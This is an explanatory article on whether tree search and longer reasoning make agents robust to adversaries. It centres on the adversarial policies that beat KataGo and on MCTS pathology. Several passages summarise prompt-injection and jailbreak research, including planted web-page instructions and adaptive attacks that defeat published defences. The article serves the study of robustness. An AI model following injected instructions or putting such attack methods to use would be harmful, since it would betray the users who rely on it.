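# Do search and inference-time computation protect capable agents from adversarial exploits?

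## Search, reasoning and adversaries: the basic concepts

Inference-time compute is the computation a system uses to make a single decision after it has been trained. A Go program uses it to examine future positions before playing a move, and a language model uses it to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. More inference-time compute usually leads to better decisions, but two well-known results give conflicting evidence on whether it also protects a system against someone looking for its mistakes.

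KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far above the level of any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat it. That opponent won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, but lost to human amateurs. At OpenAI, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, became harder to attack on many tasks the longer they reasoned.

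### The rules of Go that matter here

KataGo's losses depend on a few rules of Go, which the British Go Association's *How to Play* explains for beginners. Players take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid, and stones never move afterwards. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the grid lines. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a string and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last of those liberties, the whole string is removed from the board, however large it is, so one capture can overturn a game that looked won.

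Whether a group of stones survives depends on its eyes, the empty spaces it encloses. A player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. A group with two separate eyes is therefore permanently safe, or "alive", because the opponent would have to fill both eyes and may not fill either one first. A group that cannot make two eyes and is surrounded by live enemy stones is "dead", even if its stones stay on the board until the end. A ring, which is a string that loops round and joins up with itself with enemy stones inside, needs two eyes or an escape route like any other string. Wang and colleagues got their 72% with the cyclic attack, in which the attacker lures KataGo into building such a ring and then captures it.

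A player with nothing left to gain may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Matches between programs skip that step. KataGo's games against the adversary used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp's *The game of Go* (2014) sets out. Under these rules, a player scores every point that holds one of their own stones and every empty point that connects only to their own colour. An uncaptured dead stone can therefore prevent a player from scoring the empty points around it.

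The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won this way, by getting KataGo to pass too soon when it played without search. Some observers attributed the result to KataGo following human scoring habits. The researchers reply that they had turned off every human-style option and that KataGo had trained on variants of these rules. They then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which discovered the ring attack.

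### A network that judges and a search that looks ahead

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. An agent of this type has two parts. One is a neural network $f$ with trained weights $\theta$, which takes a position $s$ and outputs

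$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$, called the policy prior, gives each move a probability before any search. The number $v$ estimates how the game will end from the current position, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The part of the network that produces $v$ is the agent's evaluator.

The other part is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves with a high prior, a high average value so far and few earlier passes. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the search adds it, runs the network on it and updates the average value of every move along the path with the result. Each pass is called a visit, and the search budget is the number of visits allowed per move. When the budget runs out, the agent normally plays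 the move with the most visits. The prior makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the champion conventional program it defeated.

Training ties the two parts together. The program plays against itself, with the search choosing moves for both sides, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

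where $z$ is the actual result of the game and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of visits that the search gave each move. The squared term pulls the value estimate towards real results. The logarithmic term pulls the prior towards the moves that the search preferred, and the term with the constant $c$ keeps the weights small.

The network therefore learns Go from positions that arise when it plays itself. Isolated rings seldom arise in these games, and David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested to Wang and colleagues that programs of this kind struggle to judge them. Searching during a game does not retrain the network. The search uses the same network to evaluate positions further ahead, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game and the rules determine the winner.

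Search works very well in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues estimated that the KataGo network without search plays like a weak professional. With 512 visits a move, it gained roughly 1,760 Elo points, which put it more than 600 points above the best human. A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about ten games in eleven.

### Three uses of inference-time compute

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model first generates intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, in which it may restate the task, try an approach, check the result and start again. It then produces an answer that depends on all of that text. The reasoning budget is the number of tokens the model may generate before answering. In their text experiments, Zaremba and colleagues varied only the requested reasoning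 effort, without extra training against the attacks or telling the models what kind of attack to expect.

Chain-of-thought reasoning differs from tree search, though people call both "thinking longer". A Go program can simulate a move exactly, because the rules fix the position that follows, and it keeps many alternatives open, each with a numerical score. A chain of thought is a single line of text. There are no fixed rules for computing the consequences of a step, and usually nothing outside the model scores the steps as they appear. If an early step is wrong, the same model has to correct it in a later step.

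Developers can also use compute for sampling, in which the model generates many complete answers to the same question. A judge, which is another model or a program, scores the answers, and the system returns the best-scoring one. Extra compute produces more answers without more reasoning in each. This helps if the model sometimes answers correctly and the judge can recognise the correct answers. If the judge misses certain flaws, a larger pool is also more likely to include a bad answer that the judge fails to catch.

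A system can combine these methods, for example by sampling a hundred chains of thought and picking one. But the methods rely on learned judgement at different points, so a result about one does not apply to the others without further argument. KataGo's defeats are evidence about tree search with a flawed value network, and the OpenAI results are about sequential reasoning.

### Kinds of attack

The adversary is the agent or person mounting an attack, and the victim is the agent under attack. Many attacks on game-playing networks tamper with what the victim observes, which a real opponent can seldom do. In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker was instead another player in the same environment and could influence the victim only by acting. It won reliably in contests between simulated humanoid robots, using movements that looked random and uncoordinated.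 An adversarial policy is a strategy of this kind, trained to beat one particular victim, and it may be weak against other opponents. Retraining the victim protected it from the adversary it had met, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that succeeded.

The Go adversary is the same kind of adversary. It places stones or passes like any player. Its only special access is to KataGo's network, which it can run on any position without seeing the weights. KataGo itself stays unchanged.

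Attackers target language models mostly through text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) distinguish two aims. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to extract harmful knowledge that the model is supposed to withhold. In a prompt injection, the attacker tries to trigger malicious actions remotely, typically by planting instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. In one test by Zaremba and colleagues, a model had to answer a factual question using a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED".

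The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the behaviour it wanted. In Go, this is the adversary's win rate, and the rules determine who won each game. Success is nearly as clear with the planted keyword. With requests for harmful information, Zaremba and colleagues found that even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke the policy, so a success rate on such a task partly measures how vague the policy is.

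An attacker's preparation matters as much as its goal. A static attack is fixed in advance without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attack is developed against the defended system using feedback from it. Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for a small model working as an agent. Defences that stopped nearly all of a benchmark's built-in injections let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

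A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence of robustness. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist prompt injection, tested its models with an automated attack optimiser. For most configurations the optimiser never succeeded, so it had no signal to learn from, and the paper does not count this as robustness.

The KataGo adversary is adaptive because it learned from games against KataGo. The OpenAI attacks include static ones, such as a long prompt full of examples of the wrong behaviour that is identical for every model, and adaptive ones, such as a program that rewrites its prompt after each failure.

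### Average strength and worst-case strength

Game theory has an exact measure of how badly a strategy can do. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set it out for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $v_i^*$ be the result that player $i$ can guarantee with perfect play, let $\pi_i$ be the strategy the player actually uses, and let $b(\pi_i)$ be the best response, the opposing strategy that does most damage to it. The shortfall is

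$$\delta_i(\pi) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)),$$

and exploitability is the average shortfall over the two seats. Zero means that no opponent can do better than the value of the game.

Results against ordinary opponents can greatly understate how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train an agent to play Leduc, a miniature form of poker. The agent lost 0.72 points a game against a strategy close to perfect play. Its exploitability was 2.39, so it would have lost more than three times as much against a best response. It was very slightly more exploitable than a player choosing moves at random.

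Nobody can compute a best response in Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, but a trained adversary gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. In games that end in a win or a loss, exploitability is a poor way to tell strong agents from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit. Wang and colleagues did this, and their cyclic adversary needed about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

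The adversary's games against humans show that it is a weak Go player, so that figure can't be explained by the researchers having found a more efficient way to train a better one. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary, and over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The adversary therefore beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo can beat any amateur. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the adversary still planned its moves against humans as if it were facing KataGo. They doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

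A circular relation like this is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no single scale of strength can represent it. Game theorists already knew that real games contain such cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) describe a game as a spinning top, where height represents ordinary strength and width represents the number of cycles at that strength. Wang and colleagues take this to imply that comparisons among very strong players should be mostly transitive, but their own result is evidence against this. The three-way cycle in Go is also stranger than a cycle among players of similar strength, because it includes players from both the bottom and the top of the scale.

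Self-play helps explain why the two kinds of strength diverge. Training removes weaknesses that a program's own games expose, but a weakness they seldom expose has almost no effect on training or on the program's rating until somebody looks for it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) argues that Go should be a favourable case because the game is adversarial by nature, the attacker has few legal moves, and playing well does not conflict with playing safely. Language models have none of these advantages.

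### The question, with the network held fixed

Tseng and colleagues call a system inference-compute robust if it can efficiently overcome its vulnerabilities by computing more when it makes a decision. In Go, the measure is how fast the victim's win rate against an adversary rises with its search budget. More generally, for any of these systems, it is how the attack success rate changes as the defender computes more with the trained network held fixed.

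The answer depends on what the attacker does in the meantime. Write $S(a, c)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ against a victim that spends compute $c$ on each decision. An experimenter can keep $a$ fixed and raise $c$. Or the attacker can search afresh at every level of $c$, within some budget $B$, which gives

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B)} S(a, c),$$

where $\mathcal{A}(B)$ is the set of attacks that the budget allows the attacker to find. This maximum can never lie below the curve for any single attack in the set. A fixed attack may therefore fade as the victim computes more while the best available attack stays as dangerous as before.

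The ten-million-visit result comes from a fixed attack. The adversary trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits a move and then played it at ten million, so an adversary trained at the higher budget might have won more games. Zaremba and colleagues tested both fixed attacks and attacks adapted to the model's reasoning effort in their trial with human attackers. The attackers looked for new prompts at each of five levels of effort, and the researchers then replayed the successful prompts at the other four.

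## How tree search corrects an evaluation error or passes it on

Tree search protects a program from its network's errors only if the combined evaluations from the search are better than the network's initial evaluation of the position. Whether they are depends on how an error in one evaluation combines with the others as the tree grows.

### One visit of the search

A visit consists of selection, expansion, evaluation and backup, the four operations that the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes for AlphaGo, AlphaZero's forerunner. During selection, programs of the AlphaZero type choose each move on the way down the tree by a rule called PUCT. At a position $s$, they take the move $a$ that maximises

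$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move $a$, from the viewpoint of the player to move at $s$. $P(s,a)$ is the move's policy prior. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of those that continued with $a$. The term after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, and the constant $c$ sets its weight. A move's bonus grows slowly while the search tries other moves and drops each time the search tries that move. Since $Q$ takes the viewpoint of whoever is to move, the search uses the same rule to look for the opponent's best replies.

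Expansion adds the new position at the end of the path, and evaluation gives it a value $v$, taken from the network or, if the game is over, from the actual result. Backup then adds one to each count along the path and updates each average:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \frac{v - Q(s,a)}{N(s,a)},$$

with the sign of $v$ reversed where the other player is to move. Every evaluation gets the same weight, however unreliable it is, though some newer methods weight evaluations by their uncertainty.

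A move that the search has never tried has no average value, so the program must assign it a starting value. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that KataGo takes the parent position's average and subtracts up to 0.2, and that KataGo's $c$ is 1.1.

### Isolated and systematic errors

Suppose the network rates a lost position at +0.6 when the correct value is −0.8, but evaluates the positions below it correctly. After 100 visits, the wrong value is only one of the 100 being averaged, and the average is about −0.79. The effect of an isolated error, one confined to a single position, is inversely proportional to the number of visits.

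Search can correct an evaluation error this way only if it keeps returning to the misjudged move. A move that the network overrates attracts visits, so the search soon collects evidence against it. But when the network underrates a good move, the low value discourages visits, and only the exploration bonus brings the search back. Wu saw this in informal tests of KataGo's training, where a good move could go undiscovered because a negative first evaluation kept the search from trying it again. KataGo's training therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to each move that the search has tried at the root of the tree. The guarantee doesn't cover the opponent's replies deeper in the tree.

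*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a similar dependence in chess. In some puzzles, the network, run on the starting position alone, rates a draw as the most likely result and a loss as more likely than a win. Search still finds the solution, but only because the network correctly evaluates the position after the key move. If the network had evaluated that position wrongly too, the search would have abandoned the branch.

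A systematic error recurs across a whole family of related positions. Suppose the search collects $N$ evaluations from positions with the same true value $v^*$, and each evaluation contains a shared error $b$ and an independent error $\varepsilon_i$. Their average is

$$\bar v = v^* + b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i.$$

The independent errors mostly cancel, leaving a remainder that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the shared error $b$ stays the same size no matter how many visits the search makes.

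KataGo's misjudgement of rings behaves like $b$. Most moves leave the ring on the board, so the network makes the same mistake in positions deeper in the tree. The mistake disappears only when a line of play reaches the capture and the network evaluates a board without the ring. In games that KataGo lost to the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues found that its predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In some games the prediction swung wildly before settling on a loss.

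A shared error does harm when some moves lead into the misjudged family and others avoid it, but not when it affects every available move equally, because the ranking of the moves then stays the same. The harm can therefore vary greatly from case to case. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) measured it for a program that picks teams of characters before a video-game match, by giving the search the true value of every team instead of the learned one. The learned evaluator's errors made the search 1.6 points worse on average, with almost no effect in some simulated worlds and a loss of up to 6 points in others.

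### A refutation with a low prior

The PUCT rule makes it possible to estimate how long a search will overlook a strong reply. Let $s$ be a position that KataGo is considering, with the opponent to move. One reply refutes KataGo's plan, but the network gives it a low prior $p$ and it looks worse by $\Delta$ than the reply the network favours. Until the search tries the refutation, its bonus is $c\,p\sqrt{N(s)}$. The favoured reply has meanwhile taken nearly all the visits, so its own bonus is small. The refutation gets its first visit when its bonus makes up the difference in value, which happens at about

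$$N(s) \approx \left(\frac{\Delta}{c\,p}\right)^2.$$

With $\Delta = 0.2$ and $c = 1$, close to KataGo's published settings for an untried move, that is about 400 visits for $p = 0.01$ and 40,000 for $p = 0.001$. A prior ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many visits. If the favoured reply has a prior of 0.9, its remaining bonus raises these figures to about 570 and 42,000. The figures count only visits to $s$, so if one visit in twenty from the current position passes through $s$, the search budget has to be twenty times as large.

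Different settings change these numbers but don't remove the problem. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, raises $c$ slowly as visits accumulate. With the constants given in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), the reply with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit after about 13,000 visits to the position.

The search recovers quickly if the network correctly evaluates the position after the refutation. Suppose the favoured reply is worth −0.6 to the opponent and the refutation +0.9. After 400 visits to the favoured reply, about 270 visits to the refutation bring the average for $s$ to zero, and by then the search may well have switched to another plan.

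If the network also misjudges the position after the refutation, the first visit returns another poor value and the bonus halves, so the search doesn't try the reply again until $N(s)$ has quadrupled. In general, the $n$-th visit comes after about $n^2(\Delta/cp)^2$ visits to $s$, as long as the reply keeps looking worse by $\Delta$.

| Prior of the refutation | Visits to $s$ before its first visit | Visits to $s$ before its tenth visit | Visits it receives out of ten million |
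|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 40,000 | about 158 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 | about 16 |

The search has to find the rest of the line in those few visits. If the attacker needs a second unlikely reply further down, also with a prior of 0.01, the position before that reply needs 400 visits of its own. Even if every visit to the first refutation reaches that position, the first refutation needs 400 visits, which takes $400^2 \times 400$, or 64 million, visits to $s$. The decisive capture may also lie too deep for the search to reach, a failure known as the horizon effect.

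A low prior and a wrong value are likely to occur together, although the example treats them as independent. The two outputs come from mostly the same network and are trained on the same games. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found that the network's move probabilities and value agreed with each other in the chess puzzles it couldn't solve alone. An attacker who finds a type of position that the network misjudges may therefore also have found one where the search explores the wrong moves.

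### When deeper search makes decisions worse

In the cases discussed so far, extra search was at worst wasted, but in some model games it makes play worse. Researchers found this in minimax search, the older method behind classical chess programs. Minimax examines every continuation to a fixed depth and evaluates the final positions. It then passes the values up the tree without averaging them, taking the highest value where the program is to move and the lowest where the opponent is.

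In 1980 the computer-chess researcher D. F. Beal built a simple mathematical model to show why values passed up from a deeper search are more reliable than direct evaluations. In the model, the passed-up values were slightly less reliable. *Search Versus Knowledge*, by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, quotes him calling the result "disappointing." *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved the stronger result that, for an infinite class of game trees, deeper minimax search makes the choice of move more and more random unless the search reaches the end of the game. This phenomenon is now called lookahead pathology.

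Nau's simplest tree shows how it arises. Every position is a win or a loss for the player to move, and every position has two moves. From a won position, one move keeps the win and the other throws it away. From a lost position, both moves lose. Suppose the evaluator can only answer "win" or "loss". Let $x$ be the probability that the search misreads a lost position at some level of the tree, and $y$ the probability that it misreads a won one, with all errors independent. One level higher, the probabilities are

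$$x' = 1-(1-y)^2, \qquad y' = x(1-y).$$

The first formula holds because both moves from a lost position lead to positions the opponent wins, and misjudging either one makes the original position look won. When the error rate is small, this nearly doubles it. The second formula holds because a won position looks lost only if the search misjudges the winning move and correctly rejects the losing one, so that error rate barely changes. Since won and lost positions alternate down the tree, the rates of both kinds of error roughly double every two levels.

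If the evaluator is wrong 5% of the time, a search one move deep picks the winning move 95% of the time. At three moves the figure is 91%, at five it is 84%, and at nine it is 65%. Choosing randomly between the two available moves would give 50%. As the depth increases, the search more often gives both moves the same value, which leaves the program no basis for choosing between them.

Deeper search can worsen play even when the evaluator improves towards the end of the game. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) studied a game devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two players take turns halving a board of random ones and zeros, one cutting vertically and the other horizontally, and the last remaining square decides the winner. Counting the ones is a natural way to evaluate a position, and it becomes far more accurate as the board shrinks. Searching deeper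 generally helped when at most seven moves remained, but it increasingly hurt in longer games.

Chess programs nevertheless play better when they search deeper, and researchers have offered several explanations. Beal, Nau and others pointed to the similarity of neighbouring positions. In real games, moves from a strong position mostly lead to other strong positions, whereas the models can place good and bad positions next to each other at random. Pearl objected that this similarity is too weak in chess, where one bad move can ruin almost any position. He thought deeper search helps in chess because blunders end some lines early. Evaluations just before such an ending are unusually reliable, and deeper search reaches more of them. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* supports Pearl's idea, reporting that pathology disappears from a tree if each position ends the game with a probability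 above a certain threshold.

Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, traces the pathology to the models' assumption that an evaluator mistakes wins for losses equally often at every depth. Luštrek's model instead gives each position a numerical value that changes by a limited amount with each move, and adds random noise to each evaluation. Positions far from a balanced starting point are often clearly won or lost, so the noise seldom causes this mistake there. That alone removes the pathology, unless the evaluator can give only a few distinct values.

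Sadikov and colleagues tested this in the endgame of king and rook against king, for which a database gives the exact number of moves to mate in all 28,056 distinct positions. They added random noise to those numbers and ran minimax up to 32 single moves deep. The values minimax returned were biased, because taking the lowest of several noisy numbers favours those that err on the low side. (The same effect inflates the winner's score when a noisy judge picks the best of many answers.) But the bias shifted the values of all positions by similar amounts, so the ranking of moves still improved. Play got better with depth and then levelled off when the noise was moderate, but when it was very heavy the program couldn't force mate within the 50 moves allowed.

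These explanations are compatible because each removes a different unrealistic assumption from the early models, but none guarantees that deeper search is safe throughout a game. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau argue in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that every game that both players can win should contain some sections where deeper search gives worse play. An opponent who could find those sections would have a reason to steer towards them, although the argument does not locate any in Go.

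### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS averages values instead of taking the highest or lowest, and it searches some moves more than others. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found that it can still suffer from the same problem. They studied UCT, an older form of MCTS that has no policy prior and uses the exploration bonus $c\sqrt{\log N(s)/N(s,a)}$.

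Their artificial games have one main setting, the critical rate $\gamma$. From every won position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses with probability $\gamma$, so a higher $\gamma$ makes mistakes more common. The researchers drew the evaluations from the distribution of scores that Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 visits.

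At a critical rate of $\gamma = 1$, more search led to worse decisions regardless of the other settings. At 0.9 this happened mainly when there were many moves to choose from and the exploration constant was large, and at 0.5 the effect almost vanished. Positions with high critical rates also occur in real chess. The researchers estimated the rates with deep Stockfish searches, and 40–50% of the positions they sampled were above 0.9.

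Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that at $\gamma = 1$ UCT can go wrong even with perfect evaluations if its exploration constant is large enough. A search that explores too widely fills in the tree level by level. Deep in the tree, the share of won positions is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one, so averaging over all of them erases the difference between the moves. The theorem requires a very large constant, about 330 for a budget of 100 visits, but in the experiments the problem appeared at much lower values.

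This is weaker evidence about KataGo than about UCT. KataGo's policy prior concentrates its search, which works against exploring too widely. KataGo also normally plays the most visited move, while the UCT program in these tests played the one with the highest average. Chess mixes positions with high and low critical rates, whereas each artificial game keeps one rate throughout. Even UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's board-splitting games. Search makes KataGo much stronger at Go, so its play cannot be pathological in general.

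### What convergence guarantees promise

Mathematicians have proved that some forms of MCTS find the best move if the number of visits grows without limit. The best-known argument, which Kocsis and Szepesvári published for UCT in 2006, had a gap. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that it relied on average values settling faster than they can be expected to while the search keeps changing its choices lower in the tree. They repaired the result with a larger exploration bonus, similar in form to the one in AlphaGo Zero.

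Their theorem covers problems with discounting, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives. If the evaluator's error is at most $\varepsilon_0$ at the bottom of the tree, then after $n$ visits the error at the top is at most

$$\delta\,\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2}),$$

where $\delta$ is a number below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree. More visits shrink only the second term. The first is what remains of the evaluator's own error, and reducing it takes a deeper tree or a better evaluator.

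Depth helps in this bound because of discounting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that each level of lookahead multiplies the evaluator's error by the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, twenty levels reduce the error to about an eighth. In Go a win counts the same whenever it comes, so the factor is 1 and an error can pass up through any number of levels at full size, as systematic errors do.

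Every legal move with a prior above zero has a bonus that keeps growing until the search tries it. Because Go games end, a search with unlimited visits would eventually play every line out to its result, and the results under the rules would correct the network's errors. However, the tree this requires is far too large for any computer to build.

Convergence can also be extremely slow in much smaller trees. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analyse AlphaZero's selection rule on a chain of $D$ decisions, adapting an example from *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*. At each step the program can stop and collect a reward or continue. The reward for stopping falls slightly with every step, but continuing to the end earns the largest reward of all. With equal priors for the two moves, each level requires roughly the square of the visits that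 the level below it needs, the same squaring as in the example of two unlikely replies. The number of visits before the search first finds the best ending is therefore at least

$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}},$$

where $c$ here already includes the prior. For $D = 20$ and $c = 2$ this comes to $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. (The paper prints a figure above $10^{200}$, apparently because it used natural logarithms in the calculation.) Checking every line in a two-move tree of that depth would take about a million steps.

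The chain is a worst case designed to mislead the search, and the bound would not apply to a program that never revisits finished lines. Nguyen and Ramanujan add that such a construction does not carry over to two-player games, where a winning strategy must answer every reply, so it cannot depend on a single hidden ending. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues more broadly that such worst-case results do not explain why MCTS plays Go so well with the limited number of visits available during a game.

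Neither kind of theorem predicts how a particular program will behave at a thousand visits or ten million. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend running the search at a range of budgets in the intended setting and plotting the results to see whether its decisions improve.

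## How far search protected KataGo against trained adversaries

Wang and colleagues found two attacks that beat KataGo. The pass attack stopped working once KataGo used a few dozen visits a move, but the cyclic attack still won most games when KataGo used ten million.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

The adversary is the same kind of program as KataGo, but its network has 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. It starts from random weights and trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. Unlike a program in self-play, it learns only from its own turns, since imitating KataGo's moves would not help it beat KataGo.

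An untrained network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a series of opponents of rising strength. For the cyclic attack, the adversary first faced an early, weak KataGo network without search and then ten later ones. Once it could beat the strongest of these, it faced the same network with search, which increased in steps from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary advanced when its win rate passed a threshold, set at 50% at first and 75% in the stages with search.

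The adversary also searches before it moves, normally with 600 visits. Standard MCTS would use the adversary's own network to predict KataGo's replies, which it does poorly. The researchers' variant, adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS), applies the PUCT rule only where the adversary is to move and uses KataGo's network where KataGo is to move.

One version, A-MCTS-S, samples KataGo's reply from its policy prior. This takes only one evaluation per reply and accurately models KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when it searches. The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, simulates KataGo's search at each position where KataGo is to move. It can model KataGo with search accurately, but it multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of visits it simulates. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, an adversary using 600 visits could need about 2.5 million evaluations for a single move.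 The researchers therefore trained with A-MCTS-S, even in stages where KataGo was searching, and used A-MCTS-R only for tests.

### A few visits stop the pass attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search and won 1,047 of 1,048 games. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes how it won. The adversary secures one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo must capture these stones for its territory to count, and could easily do so, but it passes first. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

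A small amount of search was enough to protect KataGo from the adversary. With A-MCTS-S, the adversary won all 160 games when KataGo did not search, but only 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. With A-MCTS-R, it won 88% when KataGo used 8 visits and 8% at 16. Neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more, even when the adversary used more visits itself. KataGo was the same program with the same budget in both 8-visit tests, so the difference between 15% and 88% comes entirely from the adversary.

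The rules probably explain why so few visits are enough. A second consecutive pass ends the game, so the search can find the refutation just one reply after the mistaken pass and score the result without the flawed evaluator.

Much cruder opponents exploited the same flaw. A hard-coded strategy of random moves along the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. An older KataGo network lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves. When the researchers barred that network from passing early, it no longer lost to either strategy. Searching with four visits per move also made both networks much harder to exploit in this way.

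### The cyclic attack survives ten million visits

When KataGo was barred from passing early, it beat the pass adversary in all 1,000 test games. Search had much less effect on the cyclic adversary, which Wang and colleagues trained against this version of KataGo. The table gives the cyclic adversary's win rates, with exact 95% confidence intervals based on the number of games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Early passing barred? | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% interval |
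|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The adversary did slightly better against the undefended program, so it was not exploiting odd behaviour that the passing rule had introduced. Search did reduce the adversary's win rate, since the interval at one million visits lies wholly below the one at 4,096. The further drop from 82% to 72% at ten million visits could easily be chance, because it is a difference of five games out of fifty. The ten-million-visit games also used 1,024 parallel search threads, which tends to make a program weaker than the same number of visits on fewer threads.

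These budgets go far beyond normal use. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 128 visits a move. They got this figure by linking KataGo's results to those of ELF OpenGo, another Go program, which won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The estimate assumes that strength is transitive, which is reasonable for ordinary opponents but not for this adversary. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The sample games at that budget on the project's page *Cyclic attack* last between 306 and 553 moves, half of them KataGo's, so one game would take at least six days on such hardware.

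A rough comparison in Elo points shows that search clearly helped KataGo much less against the adversary than in ordinary games. Cutting the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72% equals a gain of about 460 Elo points for KataGo. The search budget doubled about 11 times between those two results, so KataGo gained about 40 points per doubling. For ordinary games, Wang and colleagues estimate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points to an older KataGo network, or nearly 150 per doubling. Their estimate is an extrapolation, and fifty games leave the figure against the adversary uncertain too, but the difference between the two is large.

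The adversary gives up most of the board to build its trap, so it either captures a huge group or loses heavily. In the sample games at ten million visits, it won by 90 to 168 points and lost by 128 and 283.

In a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu suggested why the network misjudges rings so consistently. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long string, the network could learn to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding the liberties at each one. This works for a string that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can keep circulating and count the same liberties again, which makes the string look much safer than it is. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play puts little pressure on the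 network to learn a better method.

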